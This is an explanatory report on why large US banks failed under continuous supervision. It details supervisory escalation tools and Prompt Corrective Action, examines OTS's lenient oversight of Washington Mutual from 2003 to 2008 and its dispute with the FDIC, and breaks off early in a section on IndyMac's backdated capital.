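# Bank supervisory failures despite continuous oversight, from Washington Mutual to Silicon Valley Bank

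## How continuous bank supervision works and how a finding should escalate

Bank supervisors examine individual banks, judge whether they are sound and press their managers to correct weaknesses. Their work complements bank regulation, the general rules that every bank must meet, such as minimum levels of capital. In the United States, several public agencies share the work of supervision. They examine small banks every 12 or 18 months. Large banks are under continuous supervision, which means that each has an assigned team of examiners who follow it all year.

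Large banks have failed under continuous supervision. Washington Mutual and IndyMac, both mortgage lenders, collapsed in 2008, and Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank followed in the spring of 2023. These failures happened only partly because supervisors were unaware of problems. According to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, supervisors had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement action that would have obliged either bank to act on them.

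Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained in a February 2024 speech why governments watch banks so closely. Deposit insurance protects savers, but it means that a bank does not bear the full cost of its risks. General rules set minimum standards, and supervision deals with banks whose risks differ from the typical bank's. Barr added that supervisors do not manage banks or aim to prevent every failure. On that view, a bank can fail even when its supervisors have done their job. Judging supervisors therefore requires establishing, in each case, what the examiners knew, when they knew it, and which of their tools they used.

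### Who supervises which bank

A bank's charter largely determines its primary supervisor, the federal agency that leads its supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises nationally chartered banks and federal savings associations. Savings associations, or thrifts, are lenders that traditionally specialise in home mortgages. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that choose to join the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the primary federal supervisor of state-chartered banks that don't join, and it also runs the insurance fund that repays depositors when a bank fails. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks, so one banking group may answer to two federal agencies.

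The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington has the authority to examine banks and delegates it to twelve regional Reserve Banks. The examiners who know a bank best therefore work for a Reserve Bank, while any recommendation for a formal order goes to the Board's lawyers and supervision staff.

States examine the banks they charter. The Federal Reserve tells its examiners to work jointly with the state agency, and for some banks the two agencies lead examinations in alternate years. The Federal Reserve must also coordinate with the state when it considers escalating a problem, which can lengthen the process.

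Until 2011, a separate agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was the primary supervisor of federal savings associations, including Washington Mutual and IndyMac. The OCC then took over, and a manual from OCC (2011) replaced the thrift agency's enforcement handbook.

The FDIC acts as back-up supervisor for banks that another agency primarily supervises. Its staff work with the primary supervisor to spot emerging risks and assess large, complex banks, because the insurance fund pays if one of them fails. The primary supervisor sets the bank's official rating and normally brings any enforcement action. The FDIC can therefore identify a danger but have to persuade the primary supervisor to act on it.

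### A supervisory year at a large bank

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 for sound banks with less than $3 billion in assets. At large banks, the agencies spread this work over the year, and OCC teams are sometimes based inside the bank. In March 2024, the OCC had 28 institutions in its large-bank programme, and the FDIC had 55 under continuous examination.

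Between examinations, the team monitors the bank's condition and decides where to look more closely. It then carries out targeted examinations, each covering one or two activities, such as how the bank would raise cash in a crisis. According to a public Federal Reserve guide, examiners choose the scope, then write to the bank to request documents and interviews. They review the documents, run tests and hold the interviews, then send the bank a written assessment. When the bank reports that it has fixed a weakness, they return to check. Supervisors also run "horizontal" reviews, in which they ask several banks the same questions at the same time to see which one differs from the rest.

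At the end of the cycle, examiners bring the results together in an annual report and a rating. The rating system, CAMELS, is named for its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and add a composite score on the same scale. The composite is not an average, so a bank with a poor liquidity score can still have a composite of 2. Both the rating and the findings are confidential.

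The report goes to the board of directors, which must ensure that management corrects the problems. The Federal Reserve's June 2013 guidance, *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, also requires the board to reply in writing.

The Federal Reserve expects its examiners to send a large bank their letter within 60 days of closing an examination. At the one large bank whose letters GAO checked, 56 percent of 160 letters met that target, and the late ones missed it by a median of 28 days. Fixing the problems takes far longer. GAO estimated that 72 percent of the 6,866 findings the Federal Reserve issued to all its banks between January 2018 and May 2023 closed within two years, and another 15 percent in the third year. On these figures, it is not unusual for a finding to stay open for more than a year, past the annual cycle that produced it, so it is hard to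 tell from age alone whether a bank is working on a difficult repair or ignoring its examiners.

### The escalation ladder

Escalation means moving an unresolved problem to a stronger tool or a higher decision-maker. The main rungs, from the mildest up, are these.

| Rung | Who decides | Public? | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral comment or observation | Examiners | No | Nothing; it is advice |
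| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Examination team, after internal review | No | Reply in writing and correct the problem within a reasonable period |
| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA), Federal Reserve only | Examination team, after internal review | No | Start correcting at once and commit to dates |
| Rating downgrade | Primary supervisor | No | No specific act, but a composite of 3 or worse usually leads to the next rungs |
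| Informal enforcement action | Agency, with the board's agreement | No | Keep commitments that no court will enforce |
| Formal enforcement action | Agency's senior officials | Normally yes | Obey a legal order or face penalties |
| Closure | Usually the chartering authority | Yes | Hand over control, normally to the FDIC as receiver |

An MRA concerns an important weakness that the bank has some time to fix. The Federal Reserve reserves the MRIA for urgent matters: significant risks to the bank's safety, serious breaches of law, potential for significant harm to consumers, and repeat criticisms that have grown in importance because the bank did too little about them. A neglected MRA can therefore become an MRIA without any new discovery. For these lower-level findings, the OCC had only the MRA during the period of the failures, while the FDIC used "supervisory recommendations" and, above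 them, "matters requiring board attention". The law firm Orrick reports that the Federal Reserve (Orrick, 2026) and the OCC and FDIC (*OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026) have since narrowed the grounds for these findings.

Both kinds of finding are worded as commands; in the standard Federal Reserve wording, the board "is required to" act. But a finding is not a legal order, so a court would not enforce it against a bank that disregards it. The Federal Reserve explains that the written record lets examiners build a case for an enforcement action if the bank fails to respond.

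Escalation usually depends on a downgrade of the bank's composite rating. Under Federal Reserve guidance, a composite of 3 generally calls for an informal action and a 4 or 5 for a formal one. At the OCC, a 3 makes a formal action likely, while the FDIC typically takes informal or formal action at 3 or worse. None of these actions is automatic. Federal Reserve examiners weigh ten factors, including the number of open findings and the bank's record of fixing problems promptly. If the composite stays at 2 for too long, supervisors lack the usual reason to take stronger action, however many MRAs have accumulated.

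The usual informal action is a memorandum of understanding. The OCC's enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), describes it as a document that the OCC drafts and the bank agrees to. It looks much like a formal order but is not legally binding, though a board's failure to keep its commitments is strong evidence for further action. The bank may disclose the memorandum only under narrow rules, so depositors and investors normally don't learn about it.

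A cease-and-desist order can stop a practice, limit growth, force the sale of assets or require the bank to hire qualified officers. The OCC can enforce it in federal court, a violation can bring fines, and a wilful violation is itself a ground for closing the bank. If the directors agree to the order, it is called a consent order and has the same force. If they refuse, the OCC must serve charges and go through a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the bank can appeal the result. If delay could ruin the bank, the OCC can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately.

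The OCC aims to present a proposed action within 180 days of starting the examination that led to it. The Federal Reserve had no such limit for complex cases when GAO reviewed it. For example, the Federal Reserve downgraded one large institution in June 2022 and issued an informal action ten months later.

Supervisors may skip steps. The OCC reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time, and it recognises in its manual that a step-by-step approach may not suit a bank close to failure. But it also tells staff there to use the least intervention reasonably necessary and generally to let the bank fix the problem first. This is sensible because orders are costly and many banks do fix what examiners find. It also means that the usual pace of escalation depends heavily on the bank.

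Who can close a bank depends on its charter. The OCC can close a national bank, and a state can close a bank it chartered, as state supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, according to a March 2024 GAO report.

### Prompt Corrective Action

The steps described so far are left to the supervisor's discretion. Prompt Corrective Action, which Congress created in 1991, limits that discretion by requiring specific measures based on a bank's capital. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund. The rules use several ratios of capital to assets. The leverage ratio uses total assets, while the risk-based ratios count safer assets at less than their full value. The strictest risk-based ratio counts only "common equity tier 1" as capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity and retained profits.

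The thresholds below for the top category come from *Assessment pricing methods* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Those for the second come from *Minimum capital requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, and those for the two lowest come from the OCC's category definitions, also in the eCFR. The measures are the ones the OCC lists. Each category keeps the restrictions of the one above it.

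| Category | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividend or management fee that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on brokered deposits, which a bank gathers through intermediaries |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Limits on growth, acquisitions and new business; a plan to restore capital within 45 days |
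| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay; at least one further measure, such as raising capital, shrinking or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less (replaces both ratios) | | Receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless the OCC and the FDIC agree on an extension or a better course |

The top category also requires tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure, of at least 8 percent and total capital of at least 10 percent. For the second category, the minimums are 6 and 8 percent. A bank that fails any one test drops to a lower category.

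A loss that is small relative to a bank's assets can move it into a lower capital category. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital, all of it tangible equity, has a leverage ratio of 5 percent. A loss of a little over $1 billion would make it undercapitalized, and a loss of about $3.1 billion would make it critically undercapitalized.

The thresholds were somewhat different at the time of the 2008 failures. The savings-association version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital category definitions* has no common-equity test and sets the top category at 10 percent total capital, 6 percent tier 1 and 5 percent leverage. It also excludes from the top category any bank under a formal order to hold a particular level of capital. A bank under such an order can therefore lose its top status, and with it unrestricted access to brokered deposits, even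 when its ratios meet the thresholds.

Capital tends to fall late in a bank's decline, after management, lending or funding has already gone wrong. How well capital triggers have worked is disputed. A bank with ample reported capital can lose its depositors in days without reaching any of these triggers.

### Forbearance, deference and three ways to fail

Supervision can go wrong on the discretionary part of the ladder through forbearance or deference to management. Forbearance means choosing not to apply a measure that the bank's condition warrants, as when an examiner believes a bank deserves a 3 but leaves it at 2. Deference means accepting the bank's own account, assurances or timetable in place of the supervisor's judgement, as when an examiner believes a bank deserves a 2 because the chief executive has promised a repair by June. Some deference is built into the system, since OCC staff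 negotiate the repair date with the bank and weigh its managers' willingness to act. It becomes a fault when the bank repeatedly fails to keep its promises and the supervisor's view of it does not change.

Supervisors may fail to see a danger, see it but fail to act, or act without the power to compel the bank to respond. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) distinguished the first two failures. It found that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and did not take sufficient steps to address those they had identified.

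In practice, the line between noticing a problem and understanding its severity is unclear. An examiner can write an accurate MRA about a poor risk model without any idea of the loss the model conceals. Many findings on file show that supervisors saw problems, but not whether they understood how serious those problems were.

The third failure, a lack of power to compel the bank to act, is the hardest to establish. A back-up supervisor may depend on another agency, and a primary supervisor may face a bank that meets every numerical rule. GAO cites a 2023 report by the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, which warned that some authorities find it very difficult to impose measures on such a bank because a court might find no legal basis for them. GAO found a similar gap at the Federal Reserve. The OCC has had enforceable standards on governance and risk management for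 banks above $50 billion since 2014, and its examiners said the standards helped them escalate. The Federal Reserve had only guidance for the banks it supervises directly, and since 2021 its own rules have barred it from enforcing guidance as if it were law. GAO concluded that this may have delayed action at Silicon Valley Bank. Federal Reserve officials did not think they needed the extra rule, since the law already let them issue an order against any "unsafe or unsound practice". If they were right, the Federal Reserve already had the power to compel the bank, and a lack of power cannot explain much of the delay.

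## Washington Mutual under the Office of Thrift Supervision, 2004–2008

Washington Mutual, or WaMu, was a savings bank founded in Seattle in 1889. It had $307 billion of assets and 2,300 branches in 15 states when it failed on 25 September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), its primary supervisor, had criticised its home lending in every examination for five years.

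The fullest account of what OTS knew is the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). The law did not require the evaluation, since JPMorgan Chase bought the bank at no cost to the deposit insurance fund, but both inspectors general thought the failure was too large to leave unreviewed. Many of the internal emails come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the record of a hearing on 16 April 2010.

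OTS had enough examiners. It spent 17,825 hours on its 2003 examination of WaMu and 31,521 hours, roughly the work of 15 full-time staff, on the one that began in January 2007. It examined the bank once a year until 2006 and then moved to continuous supervision, but the hours and the bank's rating barely changed with the switch.

### The turn to riskier mortgages

In 2005 WaMu's management decided to move away from ordinary fixed-rate home loans in search of higher margins. According to an April 2006 presentation to the board, WaMu expected to gain 1.5 percent on the sale of a subprime loan (one made to a borrower with a weak credit record), compared with 0.19 percent on a fixed-rate loan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that low-risk loans shrank from two-thirds of WaMu's home lending to a quarter between 2003 and 2008.

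WaMu's main product was the option adjustable-rate mortgage, or option ARM. Each month the borrower could pay the full instalment, the interest alone, or a minimum based on a "teaser" rate that usually lasted one month. Once the teaser rate expired, the minimum no longer covered the interest, and WaMu added the shortfall to the debt. After five years, or sooner if the debt had grown too large, WaMu recalculated the minimum payment at a market rate. It expected this to raise the average payment by 60 percent. By the end of 2007, option ARMs made up $59 billion, or 47 percent, of the home loans on its balance sheet. The debt was growing on 84 percent of those option ARMs by value.

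A lender that reasonably expected to collect the unpaid interest on these loans could book it as income. WaMu booked $1.07 billion this way in 2006 and $1.42 billion in 2007, so the profit that reassured its examiners included interest that borrowers had not yet paid.

Other practices added to the risk. WaMu let borrowers state their income without proof on 73 percent of option ARMs and about 90 percent of home equity loans. It got between 48 and 70 percent of its home loans from outside brokers and correspondent lenders from 2003 to 2007, because these loans cost $1,809 each to close, compared with $5,273 for loans made by its own staff. In 2007, 14 WaMu employees oversaw more than 34,000 brokers.

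OTS knew about the high-risk lending strategy from the start. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, pointed out that OTS had required WaMu's board to approve it in January 2005.

### What the examiners wrote each year

The examiners were mainly concerned about underwriting, the checks a lender makes before granting a loan. In 2003 they judged WaMu's underwriting of single-family home loans less than satisfactory. The bank's own quality reviewers had found an error rate of 29 percent in loans from outside originators, against a tolerance of 8 percent.

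Examiners reached the same conclusion in 2004. They blamed a patchwork of lending systems left over from mergers, a sales culture focused on market share, and the high volume of lending when interest rates were low. In some samples of 2003 loans, up to 57.3 percent had critical errors. Examiners asked the board to ensure that management carried out its improvement plans.

In 2005 the examiners found that underwriting was still less than satisfactory, and warned that the deficiencies could erode the quality of the loans if left unchecked. They also warned that the market at the time was "masking potentially higher credit risk", which meant that good results did not show that the loans were good.

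That year WaMu also wanted to bring Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender owned by its parent company, into the bank. OTS staff knew of problems at Long Beach. A 2005 email put its delinquency rate at 12 percent, against about 8.25 percent for the industry, and a June memorandum said every concern about the business should "be fully addressed prior to any move". WaMu gave commitments, and the merger went ahead on 1 March 2006. That January, Lawrence Carter, the OTS examiner in charge at WaMu, had written to a superior that at some level "we have to rely on our relationship" with the bank to have the underwriting cleaned up before the business grew. In June an OTS official wrote that the agency had given WaMu the benefit of the doubt over Long Beach and, if he understood the latest finding correctly, had the same concerns six months later.

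In the 2006 examination, examiners found WaMu's ordinary lending satisfactory, though only marginally so in some areas, which was an improvement on their earlier view. They still considered subprime underwriting less than satisfactory, and management agreed to bring the errors within set limits by 31 December 2006. In October the federal banking agencies jointly issued guidance that called for tighter standards on option ARMs and similar loans. The other agencies told their banks to comply promptly, while OTS gave its thrifts more time. WaMu had calculated that full compliance would cut its loan volume by 33 percent, and its chief risk officer argued for waiting until the bank had to act.

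In 2007, after the December 2006 deadline had passed, examiners reviewed 75 subprime loans from Long Beach and again found the underwriting less than satisfactory. They told management that this was a repeat concern and that OTS would take "heightened supervisory action" unless WaMu corrected it promptly. OTS then kept WaMu's composite rating at 2, the grade for a fundamentally sound bank, in its September 2007 annual report. WaMu stopped subprime lending in the last quarter of 2007, after investors had stopped buying the loans.

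OTS did not tell WaMu to stop making stated-income mortgages until its final examination, which ran from September 2007 to September 2008. It also concluded then that management had failed to control underwriting risk, even though the bank's own credit reviewers and auditors had been warning about it for some time. WaMu had made almost $618 billion of single-family home loans between 2005 and 2007, as the findings recurred.

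The table shows these years alongside the FDIC's separate assessment of the bank. In his testimony as the FDIC's inspector general, *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank*, Rymer (2010) explained that the FDIC graded large banks every quarter from A (low risk to the insurance fund) to E (serious concern) and did not share the grades. "Criticisms" were OTS's most serious class of finding.

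| OTS report sent | OTS composite | FDIC grade at about that time | OTS findings (criticisms) | Action on safety and soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | 2 | B | 148 (25) | None |
| September 2004 | 2 | B/C | 116 (11) | None |
| August 2005 | 2 | B/C | 64 (11) | None |
| August 2006 | 2 | B/C | 45 (3) | None |
| September 2007 | 2 | C | 68 (1) | None |
| September 2008 | 3 from 27 February, 4 from 18 September | D, then E | 104 (16) | Board resolution in March, memorandum of understanding in September |

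The number of OTS criticisms fell from 25 to 1 while WaMu's loans became riskier. Better underwriting of ordinary mortgages may explain some of the decline, and bargaining explains at least a little of it. In May 2006, a WaMu employee wrote in an email that a colleague had got OTS "to see the light" and downgrade a finding on home-loan underwriting from a criticism to a recommendation, the next class down.

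### One finding from 2004 to the failure

Loan officers' pay at WaMu shows how a problem could persist despite repeated examination. In 2004 OTS examiners found that WaMu's incentive scheme did not reward loan staff for the quality of their loans. They recommended basing bonuses partly on loan-quality goals. WaMu drew up an improved scheme, and OTS closed the finding.

In June 2005 the examiners found that WaMu had not implemented the scheme as designed. They reported that the scheme still did not satisfactorily reward good loans and again asked the bank to fix it. The OTS did not sanction the bank for breaking its promise.

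In 2008 WaMu's own investigators found rampant fraud at one of the bank's most productive loan offices, and bank staff blamed incentives that put speed ahead of quality. An earlier internal inquiry had already found signs of fraud in 58 percent of loans at one top office and 83 percent at another. On 19 June 2008, three months before the bank failed, OTS wrote to WaMu that the case raised the question of whether such weaknesses existed throughout the organisation, since many of the issues had come up before.

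OTS was wrong to close the finding in 2004 when WaMu produced a design for changing staff pay, before anyone had checked that pay had changed. The bank's habit of replacing managers made this kind of deference easier. Examiners told the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General that WaMu would often replace the head of a business after a serious finding, then ask for time for the new head to carry out a plan. Each request was reasonable by itself, but together they kept restarting the period allowed for fixing problems.

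OTS was also poorly placed to notice the pattern because it relied largely on WaMu's own database to track whether WaMu had corrected its faults. Examiners were supposed to check the entries and sign them off, but the inspectors found sign-offs on only three of the eight status reports they reviewed. In 2006 WaMu stopped marking which findings were repeats. OTS got its own follow-up system in October 2007 and used it for its other thrifts, but did not fully use it for WaMu.

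### More than 500 findings and no order to fix them

The inspectors counted 545 OTS findings on Washington Mutual's safety and soundness from 2003 to 2008. Of these, 447 required correction, including 67 criticisms. Another 96 were "observations", which OTS did not regard as matters of supervisory concern, and two had no recorded class. Since 148 of the 545 findings date from 2003, the total for 2004 to 2008 is 397. The common summary that OTS recorded over 500 serious deficiencies and took no public enforcement action is broadly right but overstates the number of serious deficiencies.

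It is much less certain how many of the 545 criticisms WaMu left uncorrected. The inspectors asked OTS about only 39 criticisms that appeared to be open. Sixteen of them, or 41 percent, dated from 2008 and were unresolved when the bank failed. OTS could document the closure of 16 others, half of them only through handwritten notes on WaMu's own reports. For the remaining seven, it had no evidence or said that a newer finding on the same subject had replaced the old one. Senator Tom Coburn told the hearing that 41 percent of all 545 were still outstanding at the failure, but that figure applies only to the 39 the inspectors asked about.

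On 17 October 2007, OTS issued a formal cease-and-desist order against WaMu, its largest bank, over the bank's controls against money laundering. But it never issued a formal order over the lending that brought the bank down. The agency may have found it easier to act formally where it could point to breaches of specific rules than where it had to show that lending was imprudent.

### The two informal actions of 2008

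WaMu lost about $1 billion in the last quarter of 2007 and another $1 billion in the first quarter of 2008. On 27 February 2008, OTS lowered the bank's composite rating from 2 to 3. OTS policy called for formal action against a 3-rated bank if its management was weak and might be unable or unwilling to correct the problems. But in February OTS still rated WaMu's management 2, or satisfactory, which made formal action harder to justify on that ground. The examiners' own findings supported a second ground, serious failure to keep earlier commitments.

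OTS asked instead for a resolution by WaMu's board, one of the mildest informal actions. WaMu's regulatory relations officer wrote the text and sent it to Darrel Dochow, who headed OTS's West Region. The resolution endorsed a four-page slide presentation in which management proposed either to sell the bank or to raise $3 billion to $4 billion of capital. It did not mention the weaknesses that examiners had been reporting for years. Two of Dochow's regional managers objected that it required no specific corrections and that WaMu had a record of not following through. Dochow approved it anyway, and the board passed it on 17 March. That spring, he also let another thrift, IndyMac, backdate a capital contribution.

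In April private investors put $7 billion into WaMu's parent company, which passed $5 billion of it to the bank. In June, as the bank headed for a second-quarter loss of $3.2 billion, OTS told it that it would need a memorandum of understanding, which is also informal but carries more weight than a resolution. WaMu's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, pressed for delay in a series of emails about the bank's commitment and progress. In July an OTS official conceded to the bank that an outside observer would probably be surprised that no memorandum was in place. That month another official called the draft "another example of a benign supervisory document".

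OTS sent WaMu a draft memorandum of understanding on 1 August 2008. It required the bank to correct every finding by a set date, prepare a plan for raising capital, and hire a consultant to review its risk management, underwriting, management and board oversight. Three days later WaMu asked OTS to drop the review of the board, and OTS agreed, although its examiners had reported weak board oversight for years. They settled the terms by 25 August but did not sign until 7 September, 18 days before the bank closed.

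### Why OTS held back

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that OTS took profits as proof of safety. Carter wrote in September 2005 that it had been hard to justify "much more than constantly nagging" because WaMu had not suffered real losses. Examiners later told the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General that the underwriting was unsatisfactory, but that a lower rating for asset quality would have been difficult because the loans were performing and the bank was making money. Yet OTS's handbook said that for a lender with high exposure to credit risk, it was "not sufficient to demonstrate that the loans are profitable".

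The examiners have a partial defense, because a supervisor who restrains a profitable bank over losses it has not yet suffered must be ready to defend a forecast. But this applies mainly to the rating for asset quality. As the FDIC's inspector general told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, OTS could have lowered its rating of management much earlier, because examiners can see that a bank has failed to build proper controls whether or not its loans have gone bad.

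OTS's dependence on fees is a second possible reason. The agency received no tax revenue and was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised. WaMu supplied 12 to 15 percent of those fees, more than $30 million a year. A bank could also seek a different supervisor by applying for a different charter. OTS therefore had a clear incentive to keep WaMu content, but the evidence that this drove any particular decision is circumstantial. Eric Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, told the senators that he didn't know whether fees had played a part. The FDIC's conduct also counts against fees as the main cause of the generous ratings. WaMu paid the FDIC no insurance premiums from 2003 to 2006, yet the FDIC agreed with the composite rating of 2 throughout those years, also because the loans were performing.

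Fees and culture help explain more of OTS's conduct in 2008. By then WaMu was losing money, so OTS could no longer cite its profits as a reason for leniency, but it still let the bank draft one of its enforcement documents and edit the other. The attitude of senior OTS officials had been visible earlier. In May 2007 John Reich, the agency's director, emailed his staff that Killinger wanted to have lunch and described him as "my largest constituent assetwise". Levin put great weight on the word "constituent". An informal email is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with one from February 2008, the month of the first downgrade, in which an OTS official hoped that the agency would not press "unrealistic expectations or demands" on WaMu. In April 2008 an FDIC employee wrote that OTS at all levels was well aware of WaMu's political clout within the agency.

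Senior officials also overruled their staff. Besides the board resolution, the subcommittee found a 2007 dispute over loans whose borrowers stated neither income nor assets. An OTS policy official wrote that all the agencies considered such lending unsafe and unsound. The West Region called him a "Lone Ranger" and dismissed his analysis.

Senators of both parties were too generous to the examiners when they concluded from such episodes that the examiners had done their job and their superiors had failed. The examiners identified the problems, but Carter's emails show that the official closest to the bank shared the belief that only losses would justify more than nagging. The examining staff had also lowered their expectations of the bank by June 2005, when an OTS employee accepted a slow set of deadlines as "not real timely but fine for WAMU".

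### The dispute with the FDIC

Until the end of 2004, the FDIC, WaMu's back-up supervisor, was well informed about the group because it was the primary federal supervisor of a sister bank and OTS routinely used FDIC examiners. The sister bank merged into WaMu on 1 January 2005. After that, the FDIC had one dedicated examiner following WaMu and had to ask OTS before sending anyone else.

A 2002 agreement among the banking agencies governed these requests. The FDIC could join an examination if a bank posed "heightened risk", which meant a composite rating of 3 or worse, or a shortage of capital. For Washington Mutual, OTS assigned that rating. Otherwise the FDIC had to point to a material deterioration or some other development that might soon put the bank in trouble. It also had to rely as far as possible on the primary supervisor's work, so that banks did not face two sets of examiners. The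 Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General called the logic circular because the FDIC had to establish the risk before it could get the access it needed to do so.

The FDIC asked to take part in OTS's examinations of WaMu every year from 2005. OTS granted the first request but refused to let the FDIC examine Long Beach, which then belonged to the parent company rather than the bank. In January 2006 the head of OTS's West Region relayed a new policy to his staff: "Absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams." OTS refused that year's request on 1 September, saying the FDIC had not disagreed with its findings. The FDIC replied that the agreement did not require a disagreement and that WaMu's size was reason enough. After an appeal to Washington, OTS partly relented in November. It allowed the FDIC's dedicated examiner to work at WaMu while OTS's own team was there, but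 he had to send his information requests through OTS.

In 2007 OTS let FDIC examiners into WaMu but would not let them read home-loan files. The FDIC wanted the files because it doubted that OTS had reviewed enough of them to understand the risk, and because it wanted to check whether WaMu was following the new guidance on option ARMs and similar loans. OTS answered that reading files was part of examination, which was OTS's job, and not part of assessing risk to the insurance fund. This distinction had some basis in the agreement, but it kept the FDIC from seeing the best evidence of a weakness that OTS had been reporting since 2003.

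The disagreement over WaMu began in May 2008, when the FDIC objected to OTS's plan to confirm the bank's composite rating of 3. The FDIC had modeled how much capital a bank would need to survive future losses and estimated that WaMu was $5 billion short. OTS thought that the model's assumptions were faulty and that WaMu had enough capital after its parent paid it $2 billion in July. The FDIC tried to have the $5 billion written into the memorandum of understanding but settled for the capital plan.

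On 11 August the FDIC argued in writing that WaMu should be rated 4. Regional officials met on 28 August but did not resolve the matter. When the FDIC's head of supervision raised it with OTS headquarters on 8 September, OTS's chief operating officer replied that the regional offices should finish their procedure first. Two days later the FDIC told WaMu's new chief executive directly that it meant to rate the bank 4. Relations between the agencies' leaders had become poor, and one September email about Reich's dispute with Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, contained the phrase "the continuing audacity of this woman". Both agencies rated the bank 4 on 18 September, a week before the closure.

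The inspectors found that the FDIC had been obstructed, but they also criticized it. Its grades for WaMu began to fall in 2004, and in June 2005 its staff wrote about what a housing bubble might do to the bank, yet it never challenged the composite rating of 2. Its examiners said that the risks had not appeared as losses and that nobody could have foreseen how steeply house prices would fall. The FDIC contested no rating before 2008, even with the information it obtained from its visits, so wider access might have changed less than its complaints suggest.

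The FDIC could also bring an enforcement action itself, but first it had to recommend the action to OTS, wait up to 60 days and then win a vote of its own board, which included the director of OTS. In an emergency it could skip the wait, but it still needed the vote. FDIC officials briefly considered this in 2008 and decided that persuasion would be easier.

WaMu's insurance premiums did not reflect its risk either. By regulation, they depended on OTS's rating and the bank's capital, not on the FDIC's own grades. WaMu was in the cheapest category until the end of 2007. It paid only $51 million of the $216 million the FDIC charged it in 2007 and 2008, because Congress had granted a credit to older contributors. The FDIC could have made a small upward adjustment for the third quarter of 2007 but chose not to, since downgrades by the credit-rating agencies were about to raise the premium anyway.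 The FDIC estimated that liquidating WaMu would have cost about $41.5 billion, when the insurance fund held roughly $45 billion.

### Did a run close the bank?

Reich defends his agency by arguing that a depositor run closed WaMu. This accurately describes the bank's last days. Depositors withdrew about $9 billion after IndyMac failed in July, and another $16.7 billion in the eight days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September. The Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, an important lender to thrifts, was limiting how much WaMu could borrow. WaMu's reported capital stayed in the top regulatory category until the end, so Prompt Corrective Action never applied. Other lenders were also in trouble that month, and WaMu might have lasted longer in a calmer market.

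The defence is weaker as an explanation of why the bank was vulnerable. WaMu had lost more than $5 billion in the three quarters before Lehman fell, and its management expected total losses of $12 billion to $19 billion on home loans. When it looked for a buyer in September, potential bidders examined its books, but none made an offer to the bank. The inspectors concluded that loan losses would eventually have used up the capital. This never happened, but the losses already reported and management's own forecast support their conclusion well.

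A run on the bank does not excuse OTS's supervision. In September 2007, OTS gave WaMu the best possible score, a 1, for liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals. In July 2008, OTS told WaMu's directors that conditions within management's control had made the bank's performance worse.

Reich's case is stronger on the narrower point that by 2008 OTS could probably have done little to save the bank. The loans were already on the books, house prices were falling, and a public order might have led more depositors to withdraw their money. The inspectors accepted that it was speculative to claim stronger action would have prevented the failure, but they thought such action in 2006 or 2007 might have limited the losses. An order in 2005 would have had a better chance of doing so, because most of that $618 billion of lending had not yet been made. By then OTS could already point to the findings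 and a broken promise over pay, though not to a loss.

Congress abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, three months after the hearing, and its duties passed mainly to the OCC a year later. The reform ended an agency that had depended on one bank for a seventh of its income, but it was less clear whether it also dealt with the reluctance to act. Thorson had told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his office had completed 17 reviews of failed banks supervised by OTS or the OCC, and that it was "pretty commonplace" at both agencies for examiners to find problems and then hesitate.

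## IndyMac and the backdated capital of 2008

Darrel Dochow, the OTS regional director who let Washington Mutual write its own board resolution in March 2008, also oversaw IndyMac Bank, a mortgage lender in Pasadena, California. On 9 May he allowed IndyMac to treat part of a payment it received that day as capital it had held on 31 March. This kept the bank in the top capital category, which let it take brokered deposits without the FDIC's permission. OTS closed the bank on 11 July.

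The main account of IndyMac's failure is the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). The law requires such a review when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. The same office examined the backdated capital contribution in a separate report, *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009).

### A bank that depended on selling its loans

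IndyMac became a savings bank in July 2000 with about $5 billion of assets and had more than $30 billion by 2008. Its lending was much larger than its balance sheet because it planned to sell most of its loans to investors. In 2006, it produced about $90 billion of mortgages.

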